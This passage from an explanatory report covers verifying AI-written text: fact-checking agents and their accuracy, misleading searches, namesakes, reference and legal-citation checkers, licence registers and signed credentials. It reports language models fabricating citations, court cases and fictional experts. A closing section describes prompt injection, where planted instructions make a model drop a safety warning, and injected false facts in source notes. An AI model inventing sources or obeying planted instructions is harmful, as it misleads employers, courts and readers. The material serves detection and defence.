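Close reading by DeepFact's agent cost $1.16 per sentence, so checking a report with 100 checkable sentences would cost over $100. Checking related sentences in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per sentence, with an accuracy of 76.3%. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised the accuracy of the full version to 87.2%.

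### How well experts check claims

To label the sentences, Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote research questions in their own specialty, and AI systems wrote reports to answer them. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. About a quarter of the sentences they received were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by stretching a finding beyond the cases it covered.

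Working alone, these specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden sentences correctly. Rejecting every sentence would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were false. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the sentences were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 false ones.

In three further rounds, the specialists reviewed the verdicts and reasons of progressively stronger agents. They knew that both the agents and their own earlier answers could be wrong. Their score rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the agent was right about 40 sentences that a specialist had misjudged, and the specialist accepted the correction in 32 cases. The agent was wrong about 23 sentences that a specialist had judged correctly, and it misled the specialist in only 4. The agent also misjudged the other 16 sentences that specialists had got wrong, and the specialists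 corrected none of them.

Some of the improvement may have come from rechecking the sentences, since no comparison group rechecked them without an agent. The hidden sentences were also harder than average because the researchers had designed the errors to be plausible. Even so, the result gives reason to distrust benchmarks that treat one expert's label as the truth. If the expert accepts a subtly false sentence, verifiers lose points for rejecting it and gain points for accepting it. Seo and colleagues had already found wrong labels in benchmarks where the labellers were given the source, whereas the specialists here had to find the sources themselves.

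The audited labels may favour the way DeepFact's own agent interprets evidence. In the last two rounds, the specialists reviewed that agent's proposals, and the agent then competed with SAFE on the resulting labels. The 27.5-point lead may therefore be too large. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the agents involved.

Results on older datasets, whose labels the agent didn't influence, are mixed. The agent agreed with about 85% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82% in Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from chatbot answers. It agreed with only 55% in ExpertQA, in which experts rated answers to their own questions. When experts re-examined the disagreements, they often sided with the agent, which raised its estimated accuracy on the first two datasets to about 95% and 93%. A fairer benchmark would take its proposals from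 agents that aren't competing and publish the reason for each label so that others could challenge it.

### Why the cited page is not enough

Many AI-written reports cite web pages, and an easy check is to open each cited page and see whether it supports the sentence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepResearchEval* that some reports have no citations, and that those with citations still contain uncited claims. Checking only the cited pages misses these claims, so a model could avoid the check by leaving out the citation.

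A claim can be false even when the cited page supports it. For example, a conference website may call a speaker a licensed psychologist only because she supplied the text herself. Huang and colleagues add that a cited source may be outdated or disputed, or that a writer may have picked the one source that supported the claim.

Wang and colleagues built a checker that does not depend on where the citations are. It extracts statements with checkable details such as names, dates and numbers, searches the web for each one, and labels it right, wrong or unknown. They ran it on reports collected in 2025, 100 from each of nine commercial research systems. The share of statements labelled right ranged from 58.9% for Perplexity to 82.3% for Manus.

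In all nine systems, unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones. The average Manus report had 2.2 wrong statements and 8.0 unknown ones, while the average Perplexity report had 9.1 and 16.1. The published score counts only right statements as successes, so a true statement that the checker couldn't confirm lowers it as much as a false one.

The checker's labels are also uncertain. It agreed with four experts on 73% of 80 statements, with "wrong" and "unknown" counted as one label. Another expert re-examined 20 of the disagreements and judged the checker right in 70% of them, but that expert had help from GPT-5.2, which might share some of the checker's biases.

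### When searching makes the verdict worse

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) measured what a search adds to a model's own knowledge. GPT-4o wrote 47 news reports from prompts that contained false details, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. The researchers extracted 697 claims by hand, 532 of which were false. GPT-4o then judged each claim twice, once from memory and once with up to five Google results. The table omits correct verdicts with faulty reasons, which make up less than 2% of each row.

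| Claims | Evidence | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Memory | 49% | 5% | 45% |
| All | Search | 69% | 13% | 16% |
| True | Memory | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| True | Search | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| False | Memory | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| False | Search | 70% | 13% | 16% |

GPT-4o gave more right verdicts and more wrong ones with search, mainly because it left fewer claims undecided. The share of its verdicts that were wrong also rose, from about 9% without search to 16% with it. Search helped only on false claims and made GPT-4o worse on true ones, which matters for résumés, where most statements are probably true. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results.

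Google returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right 64 times. The prompt introduced the search results and then listed none, which Yao and colleagues suspect led the model to answer "false" by default. That answer was usually right because three-quarters of the claims were false, but it would usually be wrong on a set of mostly true claims.

A similar pattern appears when models answer questions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

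*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test of guessing. The researchers removed the evidence for 300 claims, leaving only passages written for other claims, so a model that still called a claim true or false was usually deciding without support. A nine-billion-parameter model gave such verdicts on 43 claims (14%) and a 27-billion-parameter model on 21 (7%), compared with 65% for GPT-4o when Google returned nothing. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer models read irrelevant passages instead of an empty list, but recent models can evidently decline to give a verdict much more often than GPT-4o did. Most of the verdicts they did give were correct, perhaps because the models remembered the answer or a passage happened to be relevant.

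Requiring a quotation didn't prevent the problem. In another version of the test, models had to quote a passage, software confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and an auditor model decided what it proved. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The models quoted a passage saying that an unrelated story came from a prank website called React 365. A small auditor accepted this as proof that the claim was false, but a larger one rejected it.

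With the real evidence restored, the more cautious 27-billion-parameter judge was right on 156 of the 300 claims and the smaller judge on 186, because the larger one left many more claims undecided. One claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The smaller judge called the claim supported, which matched the official label, while the larger one left it undecided. Someone checking a job applicant's criminal record should prefer the larger judge's answer.

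A checker needs to be able to leave a claim undecided, and it should show the basis for each verdict. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that can answer "uncertain" and labels the kind of source behind its verdict. One label means the model relied only on its own knowledge. If the model applied that label correctly, an employer could spot a guess made after a search that found nothing.

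### Namesakes

A page with the right name may be about the wrong person. Suppose a text falsely calls Ruth Adler a certified accountant, and a search finds a certified accountant of that name in another state. A checker that compares only names will accept the invented credential, and each further page about the other woman will increase its confidence.

Matching names to people is an old problem in background screening. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026), which covers searches for damaging news about bank customers, lists the usual clues: other people mentioned nearby, dates and subject matter. For Adler, a checker could compare the accountant's employers and places of work with those in the biography.

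These clues can also mislead. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) reports a test in which two of Anthropic's Claude models judged whether each of 372 pairs of author records belonged to the same person, with "unsure" as an allowed answer. The models agreed with each other on only 42% of the pairs. Both were highly confident that seven pairs matched, but one of those pairs belonged to two researchers surnamed Kim with different given names. They had worked with the same colleagues, which apparently outweighed the difference in their names.

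It is safer to identify the person before searching for credentials. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that gathers the public work of well-known experts, first runs one search to check whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the user chooses the right person, or the tool stops if no user is present. An employer could similarly ask Adler for her former names, employers and dates before searching.

### Pages that repeat one another

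Several pages that agree are strong evidence only if their writers got their information independently. Josh Richman's post about the invented EFF experts appears on both EFF's website and Techdirt, but it is a single account. A professional biography may likewise appear on an employer's site, a conference programme and a podcast page, all copied from a text that its subject wrote. A false degree in that text would then appear in all three places.

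AI-written pages can also agree without copying each other. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that language models tend to invent the same people. When asked for a pair of fictional experts, a May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together in 23% of its responses. The names then turned up across the web. A site about volcanoes introduced both as field researchers, and a clinic's site listed Elena Vasquez on its staff, with a stock photo.

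A checker that counts websites could take this as independent confirmation that Elena Vasquez exists. It might also find publications under her name. Brzozowski and Chung identified 1,655 records in Zenodo, an open research repository, that claimed to come from nonexistent journals, and Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author. The pair of names had almost disappeared from the 2026 Claude models that Brzozowski and Chung tested, but the older pages can still appear in searches.

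Real people are also named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, so a checker can't tell from the name alone whether a person is invented. Brzozowski and Chung looked for someone with that name working in the stated field at the stated institution, and found nobody in any of the cases they documented. A checker can apply the same test to an applicant's referees. It should also trace each page to its origin and count pages with the same origin as one source. Some pages are created to mislead a checker, which is a harder problem than accidental repetition.

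The wording of a query can make repetition worse, because a search for "Ruth Adler certified accountant" favours pages that make that claim. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory, avoids this in its fact-checks by searching only for the subject's name. But searching by name alone makes it easier to confuse people who share a name, so a checker needs details that identify the person without repeating the credential being checked.

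### What "not found" means

The fact-checks of LLMPEDIA also show how much "not found" depends on the subject. In a random sample of articles by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. The model had started from one subject and followed its own links to others. One link from the first subject, 94% of the claims had support and 4% had insufficient evidence. Six links away, where only about half of the subjects had a Wikipedia page, 56% had support and 43% had insufficient evidence. The share of contradicted claims never rose above 2%.

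The model may have invented more about obscure subjects, or it may have known things that the evidence didn't cover. Saeed and Razniewski stress that the data can't show which. Their article on a yearly conference of language researchers illustrates the second possibility. Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims they checked and didn't address the other six. A selection of other websites supported five of those six.

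A checker can also return "not found" when it has the evidence. In the easy condition of the search study by Pavlíček and colleagues, 34 claims were labelled "not enough information" after a single search, although the evidence was sufficient to settle them. In 33 of these cases, the judge had received all the evidence. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence contradicted this, but its verdict was "supported". The software detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Anyone who gets a "not found" result should therefore read the passages before acting on it.

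For a private person's credentials, the larger problem is that there may be nothing to find. Adler's degree, if she has one, may appear nowhere online except on pages she wrote herself. How suspicious an empty search should make an employer depends on the chance that a true claim would have left a trace that the search could find. Call that chance *d*, and let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the claim is an invention. If a search never finds support for an invented claim, then:

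**chance of invention after finding nothing = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))**

The numbers in the table are illustrative, not measured. They assume that one claim in ten is an invention.

| Claim | Chance of finding evidence if the claim is true | Chance of invention after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A private person's degree | 20% | 12% |
| A professor's doctorate, with a thorough search | 98% | 85% |
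| A professor's doctorate, with a search that overlooks 15% of the available evidence | 83% | 40% |

When a search for the private person's degree finds nothing, the chance that the degree was invented rises only from 10% to 12%. A system that deleted the degree would be removing a true qualification 88% of the time. An empty search for a professor's degree is much stronger evidence of invention, because universities usually publish their professors' qualifications. The chance of invention is then 85%, but it falls to 40% if the search was somewhat careless.

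Search engines that index the same pages will usually miss the same evidence, so running a second search doesn't justify applying the formula again as if the two searches were independent. A search under a former name, or a call to the university, adds much more information because it can find evidence the first search couldn't.

Failing to find a record of a claim is thus good evidence that it was invented when a true claim would almost certainly have left a public record and the search would almost certainly have found it. A keynote speech at a large conference with a full programme online nearly meets these conditions. For a bookkeeping certificate or an ordinary job, which does not, it is sensible to ask the applicant for a document or a contact who can confirm it.

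## Looking up references, court cases and licences

A web search can easily miss a genuine bookkeeping certificate, because nobody has to publish one. But licences, court decisions and journal articles usually leave an official record, because licensing boards list the people they license, courts file their decisions and publishers register their articles. A register lookup searches the database that would contain the item if it existed. An empty result is therefore much stronger evidence that the item doesn't exist than an empty web search, as long as the database is complete and the checker searched for the right thing.

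### How a lookup works

A reference checker first splits a reference into fields: title, authors, year, journal or conference, and any identifier. Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers register with an agency such as Crossref. The checker then searches one or more databases, compares the fields with the closest records, and reports a match, a partial match or no match.

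*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free tool that looks up references in stages. It removes formatting commands from the pasted text and searches Crossref, which holds records of more than 140 million works, for three candidate matches. If Crossref returns nothing, the tool tries Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. When the best candidate scores below 70 out of 100 or any field doesn't match, the tool also compares the author lists in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and a third index, OpenAlex. It treats authors on all three lists as confirmed. In the published procedure, a name missing from one list counts as suspect, so an incomplete record in one database can make a real author look suspect.

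Titles often differ slightly from the official record because of typing errors. Many checkers therefore count the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one title into the other:

**similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer title)**

A 60-character title with three wrong letters scores 95% for similarity. The checker needs a cut-off score, but none is ideal, because a high one rejects genuine references that omit the subtitle and a low one accepts a different paper with a similar title.

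Sometimes the database doesn't respond, often because it limits how many requests a program can make. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, recommends reporting such cases as "not checked". Reporting them as "not found" would suggest that the references were invented when the tool hasn't checked them.

### A real title with the wrong authors

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, reproduce a reference from a 2025 paper on computing education. The table compares that reference with what they found when they looked it up.

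| Field | In the reference | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Conversing with Copilot", with a long subtitle | The same |
| Authors | Di Yang, Stuart MacNeil and Andrew Petersen | Three other people |
| Year | 2024 | 2023 |

Denny and colleagues found no record of the three listed authors publishing together, and the second author's name looks like a garbled version of a well-known researcher's. A checker that searched only for the title would report a match.

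Other checkers combine several fields into one score. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker on the AtomGPT website that scores each field from 0 to 100 and weights them as follows:

**score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal or conference**

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". "Conversing with Copilot" would get 100 for its title and 0 for its authors. Its total would be between 60 and 75, depending on how well the conference matched, so the tool would call it partial. The wrong year wouldn't affect the score.

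That verdict is reasonable, but the formula has some odd consequences. A reference with an exact title always scores at least 60, so the tool can't label it likely hallucinated, however absurd the listed authors are. If the title and conference are both right, a reference with one correct surname out of five scores 80 and passes as verified. If the tool can't find any authors in the reference, it uses the title score in place of the author score, so a reference with an exact title scores at least 85.

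CheckIfExist penalises wrong authors more heavily. When the title matches well but the authors don't, it subtracts half the shortfall in the author score from the title score. "Conversing with Copilot" would get 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the tool would then deduct more points for each name it classified as invented.

A person should look at the full record before treating a partial match as an invention. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed to disagree with the records of ACM, a computing society that publishes many conference papers. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and ACM's data was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variations. Most of the 225 with real errors in the author field had left someone out. Omitting one of six authors is a common human slip, but replacing all three with other people is much harder to explain as a slip.

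### Tests of reference checkers

Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT tool on 100 references that the company GPTZero had identified as fabricated in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The tool classified 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified, so it flagged 94 if partial matches count.

The test contained no genuine references, so it can't show how often the tool flags real ones. A program that rejected everything would have scored 100. Failed lookups may also have improved the tool's result, because it gives a reference a score of zero when Semantic Scholar returns nothing, and the test counted that as a success.

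The results show why checkers need to compare authors. The fabricated references had an average title score of 62, and those labelled partial averaged 94. Of the 47 likely hallucinated references whose authors the tool could extract, 45 had author scores below 30.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes a fairer test at GESIS, a German social-science institute. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, incorrect DOIs and works they couldn't trace. They then ran five tools on the same references. The balanced accuracies in the table are calculated from their counts.

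| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 73% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 73% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 74% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 49% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 63% |

This RefChecker is unrelated to the claim-splitting tool of the same name. HalRef did no better than guessing, but it is designed for papers in the layout of one family of conferences and may have handled other formats poorly.

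The three best tools caught most of the problems but also flagged between 39% and 51% of the sound references. If a report had 40 references and one was invented, Hallucinator, at its test rates, would probably catch the invented one but also flag about 15 genuine ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete records, gaps in database coverage and limits on automated queries. The exact rates are uncertain because the test was small and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document.

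### An audit that found the wrong thing

Faulty extraction badly distorted one of İlter's own results. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced, and took this as evidence of widespread fabrication. İlter withdrew the figure in November. The new audit read the bibliographies from the authors' source files instead of from PDFs, and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14%.

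When a PDF lost the space after a DOI, the original software joined the DOI to the next word and reported the result as an invented identifier. It extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations it labelled as phantoms was a fabrication. Of these, 652 led to the cited work, and 208 matched nothing in the source bibliographies and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

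Nine of the 13 real fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. For example, one cited the real paper "Self-Refine" with its correct identifier on the preprint server arXiv, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A checker that only tested whether the identifier worked would have accepted it.

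The new audit's automatic stage also did poorly. It marked 49 references as likely fabrications, but only 5 were. It classed the other 8 fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. A further comparison of authors flagged only 2 of the 9 chimeric references, partly because some altered titles no longer led to the real paper. İlter found the fabrications by reading the entries, with help from an AI assistant. No second person checked the verdicts, so a few could be wrong.

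### Telling invention from ordinary error

People made mistakes in references long before language models existed. Abbonato cites studies in which 25% to 54% of references contained at least one inaccuracy. Counting every faulty reference as an AI invention would therefore greatly exaggerate how often AI invents references.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with this by comparing error rates over time. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. Their software looked for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It then removed sources that weren't academic works, corrected badly extracted titles and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

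Some genuine references still had no match, because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases. Their share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as ordinary error and the increase as invention. Their statistical model is more elaborate, but the basic calculation is:

**estimated inventions = number of references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models)**

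If 1.2% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.6% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 400 invented references per 100,000. The method can't show which 400 of the 1,600 unmatched references are invented.

By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social-science and law papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in these four collections in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

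Subtracting the old rate corrects for İlter's original mistake, since PDFs lost spaces before 2023 too. It doesn't correct for ordinary errors becoming more common. If authors began citing more works that the databases don't cover, the method would count some of them as invented. But estimated invention rates were higher in fields where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing, which supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

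The estimate also leaves out many false references. "Conversing with Copilot" would count as genuine, since only the title has to match. Zhao and colleagues accept a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, even if they find no record of the work itself, so an invented reference could pass once enough authors had copied it. Zhao and colleagues found that entries known only from other papers' reference lists have become much more common since 2024.

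Existing review removes only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

Different definitions can produce very different totals. Badalova and Mayr summarise an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit counted a reference only if its DOI or PubMed number led to a different work and nobody could find its title, so it left out invented references that had no such number. Both audits found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one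 in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

### Audits that check each case by hand

Other researchers confirm invented references one at a time. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers all 17,842 papers from three large conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025, including workshops. Software extracted about 740,000 references, selected those that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, and flagged any whose title had no close match. The researchers then searched for the flagged works by hand.

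They counted a reference as invented only if they found no corresponding work, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as its title and authors. By this standard, 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 contained at least one invented reference, a rise from about 0.3% to 2.6% of papers. These are minimum figures, because the software ignored many references to other publications.

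Most of the software's warnings were false. Of the 2,950 papers it flagged, only 295 (10%) contained a confirmed invented reference. The proportion was 5% among papers with one flagged reference and 77% among those with four or more, so an editor could use the number of flagged references to decide which papers to examine first.

Sakai and colleagues warn against punishing authors automatically. An author may have copied an entry for a nonexistent work from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model. The author should still correct the citation, but the error doesn't prove that a model wrote the paper.

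Denny and colleagues used an even stricter definition. They counted a reference only if repeated searches found no valid record and it contained information they could show to be false. Missing authors or venues weren't enough. One reference that qualified cited a real conference volume but gave a starting page where no article begins. At the main American conference on computing education, confirmed invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3% of papers.

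Business reports have the same problem. *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations* (Moon, 2026) describes an investigation into a paper that the consulting firm KPMG published in 2025. The same lookup works for any academic references in a business report, but no central index exists for the client projects and company statistics. Zhao and colleagues expect invented details to be more common in documents without such an index, although they didn't measure this.

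### Court cases

A legal citation usually gives the exact location of a decision. "118 Cal.App.5th 1112" means page 1112 of volume 118 in a series of California appeal decisions. A checker can open that page and compare the case name, court and date with the citation. The case that begins there is *Torres Campos*, in which, as Hobbs and Hinson note, the court sanctioned an attorney $5,000 for citing a case that doesn't exist.

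Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about AI-invented content. It normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such content, but Charlotin makes some exceptions where a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026, and Hobbs and Hinson report 2,292 from more than 40 countries by 12 November.

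These totals can't show whether the problem is growing, because they only increase and may include older decisions that Charlotin found later. Charlotin says cases have decreased this year and credits greater awareness and better models (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*).

The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows why a checker should consult the official record. In 2023 two New York attorneys cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The copies could not confirm that the decisions existed, because they came from the same source as the citations.

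An ordinary text search can also mislead, because a page may mention a decision only to explain that it is fake. One of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, now appears by name in the genuine court order punishing the attorneys. A checker therefore needs to find the decision itself. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses how legal databases have chosen to represent such invented authorities.

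The output of tools that search legal databases before answering still needs checking. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Hobbs and Hinson report that in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of the nine cases supplied by their own firm's AI tool turned out not to exist.

### Rules that require a person to check

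The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed a verification rule in September 2026 and has since adopted it. Its *FRAP and Local Rules* page shows that the court published its 2027 rules on 20 November and that they take effect on 1 January. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing, including people without a lawyer, must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson reports that the court can strike the document for a violation, treat the affected argument as waived or dismiss the appeal. It can also impose a fine or make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees.

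Lawyers already had a duty to check what they file. The Fifth Circuit considered a similar rule in 2024 but dropped it after lawyers argued that existing rules were enough, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The Tenth Circuit's clerk told Reuters that the court kept receiving filings that ignored this duty. Colorado Politics (2026) covered one such appeal, *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, in February.

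State courts are making similar rules. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that in June 2026 Connecticut's judges began requiring independent verification of AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence, and threatened sanctions that could end a case.

A certificate identifies a person who is responsible, though it doesn't prove that anyone looked carefully. Checking whether a case exists takes much less judgment than deciding whether a résumé inflates someone's duties. A lawyer who tries to open every cited decision will discover any invented ones.

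### Real sources attached to the wrong claims

A successful lookup shows only that the source exists. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven instances of misrepresented case law. A perfect lookup would have caught the ten fabrications but missed the seven misrepresentations, because those cases were real and the attorneys had misstated their contents.

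Zhao and colleagues believe that real references attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented references and harder to detect. Their audit couldn't count them because it didn't compare sources with the sentences that cited them. A document in which every reference passes a lookup may therefore still contain many false claims. Once a lookup confirms that a source exists, a verifier or a person has to read the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim.

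### Licence registers

Ruth Adler's biography says she holds a CPA licence, but her notes don't mention one. State boards of accountancy issue these licences, and you can check many people through CPAverify, a free website that collects the boards' records. Nursys does the same for nurses in participating American states and territories. A typical record gives the person's name, the type of licence, the state, and whether the licence is active.

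The table shows how an employer should interpret the possible results for Adler.

| Result | What it shows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Active licence under her name | Someone named Ruth Adler is licensed | Confirm that the applicant is the same person |
| Expired licence under her name | She has no current licence from that board, if the record is hers | Correct the claim and ask whether she has renewed |
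| No record | The board lists nobody under the details entered | Try former names, other spellings and other states |
| The website doesn't respond | Nothing | Search again later |

The main weakness of a public register is that it can't confirm that an applicant is the person listed. Anyone can copy a real accountant's name and licence number into a résumé, and the lookup will return a perfect match. The employer needs something that connects the applicant to the record, such as an identity document and a work history that fits the place and date of the licence. Nothing could have connected the Pennsylvania chatbot to a record in this way, whatever number it gave.

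A licence can also be real but too narrow to support the claim. A practical nurse's licence doesn't show that someone is a registered nurse, and a licence from one state may not permit work in another. Some boards restrict what a particular person may do. A checker should compare the type of licence, the state and any restrictions with the wording of the claim, not just record that the person is a licensed nurse.

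A licence's status can change after a lookup, so an employer should record when it checked the register and check again before the person starts work. Nursys can also notify employers when the status of a nurse's licence changes.

As with a web search, finding nothing is strong evidence only if the search would almost certainly have found a genuine record. A search can miss a real licence because of a misspelling or a change of name, so an employer should rule these out before accusing Adler.

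A valid official number doesn't always show that its holder is licensed. American health-care providers, for example, have a National Provider Identifier for billing and other administrative purposes. Its public register confirms that a provider has the number, but the government doesn't check licences when it issues one. A program that treats any valid medical number as proof of a licence will accept claims that the licensing board would reject.

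### Degrees and signed credentials

Universities don't usually publish a complete list of their graduates, so an employer has to ask the university or use a verification service. In the United States, many colleges send their records to the National Student Clearinghouse, which can confirm a degree and the date it was awarded. The service can't confirm degrees from colleges that don't take part, it may lack older records, and students can ask a college to withhold their personal information. If the result is "unable to confirm", the employer may just need to contact the college.

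A confirmed degree, like a confirmed licence, may belong to someone other than the applicant. It may also come from a diploma mill, which sells worthless degrees for little or no study and will confirm that it issued them. The employer should also check the institution's accreditation on a list that the institution doesn't control.

Some issuers now provide digitally signed credentials. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact contents of the credential, and anyone can test the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes "bookkeeping certificate in progress" to "bookkeeping certificate", the test fails. A language model can write a convincing certificate, but it can't produce a valid signature without the issuer's secret key.

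A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true. An issuer can make a mistake or lie, and anyone can create a key and call themselves a university. The checker therefore needs to get the public key from a source it trusts, such as the university's official website, rather than from the credential itself.

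The signature also remains valid after the qualification lapses. A nurse's credential from 2024 will pass the signature check in 2027 even if the board suspended her licence in between. The checker therefore has to read the expiry date and consult the issuer's current list of revoked or suspended credentials, which is another register lookup. If the issuer has no such list, the checker can use the signature to confirm only what the issuer stated when it signed.

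Someone can also present another person's credential. Some systems reduce this risk by linking the credential to a second secret key, which the holder must use when presenting the credential. This proves control of the key, but the holder could still lend it to a friend. For a job that requires a licence, the employer should still compare the name with an identity document and check the board's register on the day.

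## When sources or documents contain injected content

Injected content is text that someone puts into a source or document to change what a model writes or what a checker concludes. A demanding job advertisement can also lead a model to invent a qualification, but without anyone intending it. A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed a credential since the issuer signed it. Most résumés, notes and web pages have no signature, so a checker may be relying on text that someone has tampered with.

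### Instructions and false facts

An injected instruction is meant to change what a model does, for example by making it leave a safety warning out of a summary. An injected false fact changes only the information the model works from. If a data sheet contains a false safety rating, a model can summarise it exactly as asked and still produce a false summary.

Security researchers usually call malicious instructions in a document prompt injection. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a study of Office documents, Li (2026) distinguishes prompt injection from misinformation and points out that software built to detect malicious instructions misses misinformation. A false claim such as "Ruth Adler holds a CPA licence" contains no instruction to detect, and its wording would be the same if it were true.

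Some injected content falls between the two, such as an instruction to change a fact. The model then has to determine whether the instruction is a legitimate correction.

### A false claim that passes the check

Suppose Adler's notes are in a shared folder at a recruitment agency that earns a fee for each person it places. Someone there changes "bookkeeping certificate in progress" to "CPA licence" and "12 staff" to "120 staff". A language model then writes, "Ruth Adler holds a CPA licence and helped run payroll for 120 staff from 2019 to 2021." The table shows what a perfect verifier would conclude from each version of the notes.

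| Claim | Altered notes | Original notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adler holds a CPA licence. | Supported | Not found |
| Ruth Adler helped run payroll from 2019 to 2021. | Supported | Supported |
| The payroll covered 120 staff. | Supported | Contradicted |

The biography's factual precision is 100% against the altered notes and 33% against the originals. A better verifier wouldn't help, because this one has made no mistake. The check could even do harm, because if Adler notices the wrong number and changes 120 back to 12, the verifier will report a contradiction, and an automatic correction loop will restore the 120.

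Like the nurse's lapsed licence, the two altered details match the source but are false, so a checker needs evidence from outside the folder to expose them. The state's register would show no licence for Adler, and her former employer could say how many people were on the payroll. Comparing the notes with her own copy would also reveal the changes.

### Compliance documents

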